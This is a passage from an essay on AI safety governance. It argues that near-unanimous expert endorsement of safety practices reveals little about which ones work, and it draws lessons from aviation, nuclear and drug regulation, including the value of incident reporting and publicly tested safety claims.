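*Open Problems* shows that the field is far from settling these matters. Ziosi and colleagues sort unsolved problems into those on which scientists lack a consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but do it badly. More agreement would not help with the last kind. They also warn that an area may have few listed problems because researchers have barely explored it.

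There is a further difficulty even if experts are well informed. In 2023, 49 of the 50 practices won majority support. Suppose that only 25 of the 50 actually reduce harm. Even if the one practice without a majority is among the 25 that don't, the chance that a practice with majority support works is:

25 / 49 ≈ 51%

Learning that most experts endorsed a practice would raise the estimate by one percentage point. Even if 45 of the 50 practices work, the estimate would rise only from 90% to 45/49, or about 92%. Majority support does little to separate practices that work from those that don't when nearly every practice has it. Differences in scores might be more informative, but only outcome data could show whether higher-scoring practices work better.

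### The comparison with aviation and nuclear power

Defenders of the surveys can reply that nobody demanded such proof in aviation or nuclear power. Engineers and regulators adopted safety practices because the practices made sense, and did not wait for data that would have had to come from fatal accidents.

The history that Brundage and colleagues recount supports this only in part. The United States made some aircraft certification mandatory in 1926, with the backing of industry leaders who predicted that aviation would not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. But regulators tightened the standards considerably after high-profile accidents, including a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. In many industries, rigorous outside oversight began only after a disaster. American drug companies, for example, did not need approval to sell a new medicine until after a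 toxic product killed more than 100 people in 1937.

Nuclear engineers rely heavily on judgement because major accidents are too rare to provide useful statistics. They use hazard analysis and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a plant is safe enough to run. But they can base those arguments on physics and on the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Developers of new AI models have no comparable record of how often their safeguards fail.

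The reply therefore justifies adopting a practice before anyone has proved that it works, especially if the practice is inexpensive and the possible harm is great, but it does not turn the experts' agreement into proof. Aviation regulators could count crashes after adopting their rules and revise them, and AI regulators will need something similar, such as mandatory reports of incidents and near misses. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or refute in public. Each refuted claim would give experts some of the feedback they lacked in 2023.

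Even a proven practice can fail if companies change how they carry it out. The Boeing 737 MAX disasters happened in an industry with decades of data and one of the best safety records in the world, and Brundage and colleagues attribute them partly to excessive self-certification.
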